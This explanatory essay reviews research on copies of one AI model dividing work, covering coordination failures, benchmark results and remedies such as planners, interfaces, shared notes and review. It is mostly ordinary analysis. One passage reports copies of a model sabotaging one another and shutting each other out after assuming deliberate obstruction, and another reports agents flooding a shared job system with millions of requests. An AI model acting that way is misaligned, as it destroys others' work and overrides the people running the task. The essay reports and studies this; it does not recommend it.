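In many systems, a lead agent splits a job among subagents. *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, by Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, gives an invented example of how this can go wrong. A lead agent has to recreate Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one subagent for the moving background and another for the bird. The first misreads its task and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine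 the two into one game.

Giving the subagents the original order and the lead agent's full history would help with the misreading. But Yan still expects the bird and the background to have different visual styles, because the order doesn't specify a style and neither subagent can see the other's choice. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". In the customer database, two copies could agree that the order means merging duplicates, but one could keep each customer's newest address and the other the oldest.

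Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published a day after Yan's post in June 2025, describes a real system in which a lead agent sends subagents to search the web. In the version Anthropic evaluated, the lead agent ran Claude Opus 4 and the subagents ran Claude Sonnet 4, so the subagents were copies of one another but not of the lead agent.

At first the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The vague instruction had led the subagents to interpret the task differently and to duplicate work. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its part.

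### The same choice at the same time

Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in early 2026, a program that turns human-written code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Anthropic divided the work. While many separate tests were failing, each copy could fix a different one. A copy claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and if two copies claimed the same task, the software made the second pick another.

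This stopped working when the copies had to compile the core of the Linux operating system, a single large task. Every copy reached the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 copies did not help. Carlini then used an established compiler for most of the files and left a random selection to the copies' new compiler. The copies now ran into different bugs in different files, although their weights had not changed.

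People would probably have collided too, because Linux presented every worker with the same first bug. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives better evidence that the copies' own habits cause collisions. Thirty agents running the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and each had to name its branch, a separate line of changes to the shared code. Almost any name would have worked, but eighteen agents chose "mvp-game-loop". Two of the thirty agents picked at random would have chosen the same name between 35% and 50% of the time, depending on what the other twelve chose.

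Communication didn't always keep copies from making the same choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a program that simulates rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

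Even a shared label can make copies choose alike. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (October 2026) tested groups of four agents, each a separate call to the same model. Each agent had to choose an option with probability one third. When all four prompts contained the same random identifier, about nine groups in ten were unanimous, compared with about one in five if the choices had been independent. Numbering the agents from 1 to 4 made their choices differ, but not at random. With one model, the four agents chose the option in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, respectively.

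However, in an August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents, the independent evaluator METR found that only some of the agents in contact with each other joined the same action.

Copies can also divide work well when their parts don't depend on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, and let them coordinate on a forum. Despite the shared prompt, the agents specialized in different kinds of flaw and built their own tools. Copies of Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, while separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. But the coordinating group used about four times as many tokens and could search more of the code. Within the assigned areas, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, so the comparison doesn't show that coordinating made the agents more efficient.

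### Two copies in one program

Controlled tests can separate failures to coordinate from a lack of skill. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 652 tasks, based on 12 open-source projects, in which two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible, but usually required changes to the same code. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked in a separate workspace, but could message the other. The researchers then combined both sets of changes and tested both features.

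In the main results, each model was paired with itself, so the agents were copies. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each extra agent probably added another feature that had to work, which would explain part of the fall.

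Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise success. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, edits conflicted in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. One pair successfully divided up which lines each agent would edit, but still failed because the agents had never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner had no way to check. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to share information or answer questions. The two agents had different assignments, so these failures don't show that they read the same goal differently.

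*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 85 tasks in which two developers each send an agent to work on the same program. Both agents ran the same model, but neither knew about the other unless the researchers told it. In 50 contradictory tasks, the obvious ways to meet the two requests conflicted, for example because two new options needed the same place in a command, but there was always a solution that satisfied both. In 35 complementary tasks, the two agents' code had to work together, which could fail if, for example, one agent's code returned a list and the other's expected a different structure.

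The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the combined code met both requests. Cost is the number of tokens used, weighted roughly by price, relative to a single copy that did both jobs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory, success | Contradictory, cost | Complementary, success | Complementary, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy does both jobs | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One copy works after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
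| Side by side, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Side by side, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Side by side, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Side by side, each also told the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Missing information explains most of the loss, since copies that knew both requests did nearly as well as one copy working alone. Letting the copies ask each other helped much less. Even the best messaging arrangement, which is not in the table, reached only 32% on contradictory tasks. The copies mostly discussed the right code, but they left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21% to 23% of all messages before making their first edit. Unread messages can't explain the failures in CooperBench, where the software put each message straight into the recipient's context.

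Broken agreements also mattered less here. Mediratta and colleagues found that the agents often tried to keep their agreements and still failed, for instance because each left combining the code to the other. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, both halves passed their own tests but no combination of them worked. On complementary tasks, 53% of failures came from halves that combined cleanly but used different names or formats, the problem Yan described.

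Six other setups with openly available models showed the same pattern. Their average success on contradictory tasks fell from 60% for one agent to 19% for two working side by side. The researchers chose tasks that required coordination, so these rates don't show how often copies would clash in ordinary work.

Copies may also misjudge each other's motives when they meet a conflict. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy shutting the others out or with no settlement. The researchers had assigned the conflicting goals, so the experiment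 did not test how copies interpret a goal. But copies that read a vague order to "modernize the program" in three different ways would face a similar conflict.

### One job split among subagents

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that all serve one goal, as they would under a single manager. The study ran three coding products on 354 tasks, once with subagents allowed and once without. Codex ran GPT-5.4, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code ran Kimi K3. Since each product used one model, its subagents were presumably copies of its lead agent.

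Allowing subagents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the product. It raised one product's overall success rate by 2.3 percentage points and lowered another's by 11.9. The benefits were greatest on the longest jobs. On one set of 28 very long tasks, Claude Code completed six with subagents and two without. On 100 short repairs, its success rate fell from 83% to 59% with subagents. All three products also took longer on average, even though several agents could run at once.

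Li and colleagues compared the runs with and without subagents and found 804 instances of coordination failure. The most relevant types were these:

| Type of failure | Share of instances |
|---|---|
| Agents changed the same or related files without coordinating | 26.5% |
| A subagent's brief left out requirements | 2.9% |
| Nobody had specified how the parts should connect | 0.6% |

Many other failures came from poor timing or from spending too much of the available time on subagents. In one of the clearest cases of copies acting too much alike, two subagents each deleted and recreated a temporary folder with the same name, and one then carried on with the other's test files without noticing.

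In another run, two subagents made incompatible choices because they had no shared specification. One wrote a function for file permissions that returned a number, while the other wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The lead agent had to fix the mismatch. Both choices were reasonable, and the subagents were able to choose differently because they were assigned different files.

Missing requirements and unspecified connections make up only 3.5% of the instances, but that doesn't show that copies rarely misread vague orders. Many of the tasks involved rebuilding or translating an existing program, which specified details that a manager's order would leave open. The researchers were also classifying coordination problems, so they might not have counted a misreading that every subagent shared.

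### Remedies and their costs

A company can have one copy interpret the order and plan the work for the rest, but any misreading then reaches every copy. Mediratta and colleagues tested a planner that knew both requests and gave each to a subagent. With Opus 4.8, this setup succeeded on 58% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones. Those rates were somewhat lower than when one copy did both jobs, and the setup cost 1.58 and 1.18 times as much, respectively. With the openly available models, it used fewer tokens, but success fell from 60% to 46% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones.

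Information can get lost when it passes through a lead agent. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), one subagent's discovery reaches the others only if the lead agent recognizes that it matters and passes it on, and important details often disappear after several handoffs. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition's managing agents assumed their subagents had the same information they did, and gave overly detailed orders about code the managers hadn't studied. Each problem took separate work to fix. Naming a boss may not help much, since making one agent chief executive made little difference when Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game.

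A written interface specifies what each copy's part must receive and produce. For the customer database, it could define "old", list the records that nobody may touch, and state which address to keep when two differ. The planner has to foresee these questions, and writing down the answers takes time.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a sound division of work still failed. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing genetic sequences. The lead agent wrote the common code, then gave 20 subagents separate commands to implement and a shared interface to follow. It started them 17.5 minutes in and waited for all of them to finish, but only two had reported back when time ran out. The program passed 92 of 440 tests, and some commands were missing.

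Shared notes let copies see decisions that the planner did not foresee. Carlini's copies kept progress files for this purpose and also recorded which tasks they had claimed. But notes need rules about who acts on them. Anthropic warns that copies may investigate the same lead, or keep answering each other's notes without making progress. Time limits and file locks can prevent some of these problems.

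Showing copies more of the edit history can do harm. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, Opus 4.8 copies took turns working on a program. Letting them see earlier edits raised the share of handoffs in which a copy overwrote its predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. The copies often compared those edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts to meet it, and replaced them. A note about a change therefore needs to give its purpose as well as its content.

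When copies discuss a decision, they can also overlook information that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the ones they all knew favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. If only one of the copies working on the customer records has read the privacy lawyer's letter, the others could outvote that copy.

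Letting only one agent make changes avoids clashing edits. Yan originally advised using one agent that works through the job in order, with another model to condense its history if that grows too long. By April 2026 Cognition was using several agents on a task, but in the arrangements that Yan says work best, only one agent changes the code and the others advise it. Yan still considers large groups of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

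In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, having one copy work after the other raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54%, for almost the same number of tokens as working side by side. But it is slower, because the last of a hundred copies would have to wait for the other 99. Giving each copy its own files allows more work at once. In Anthropic's game experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and got most of its changes accepted, but its games were poor, as were the other models' games.

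### Whether a copy can check a copy

A single writer's work needs review, and Cognition has found reviews by a model with the same weights useful, even though that model might make the same mistakes. Yan reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The reviews worked best when the reviewer started without the writer's context. Yan suggests this is because the reviewer avoids the clutter that builds up over a long job and has to work out what the code does from the code itself.

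So copies don't always make the same errors, at least with bugs. But Yan doesn't report how many bugs both agents missed, or how many a different model or a person would have found. The writer also has to judge the reviewer's comments against the user's instructions, which the reviewer hasn't seen.

A reviewer that sees only the script for deleting customer records can find a bug in it, but can't tell whether the manager wanted the records deleted. Showing the reviewer the manager's order may not help much, because a fresh copy of the model is likely to read the order as a request for deletion too.
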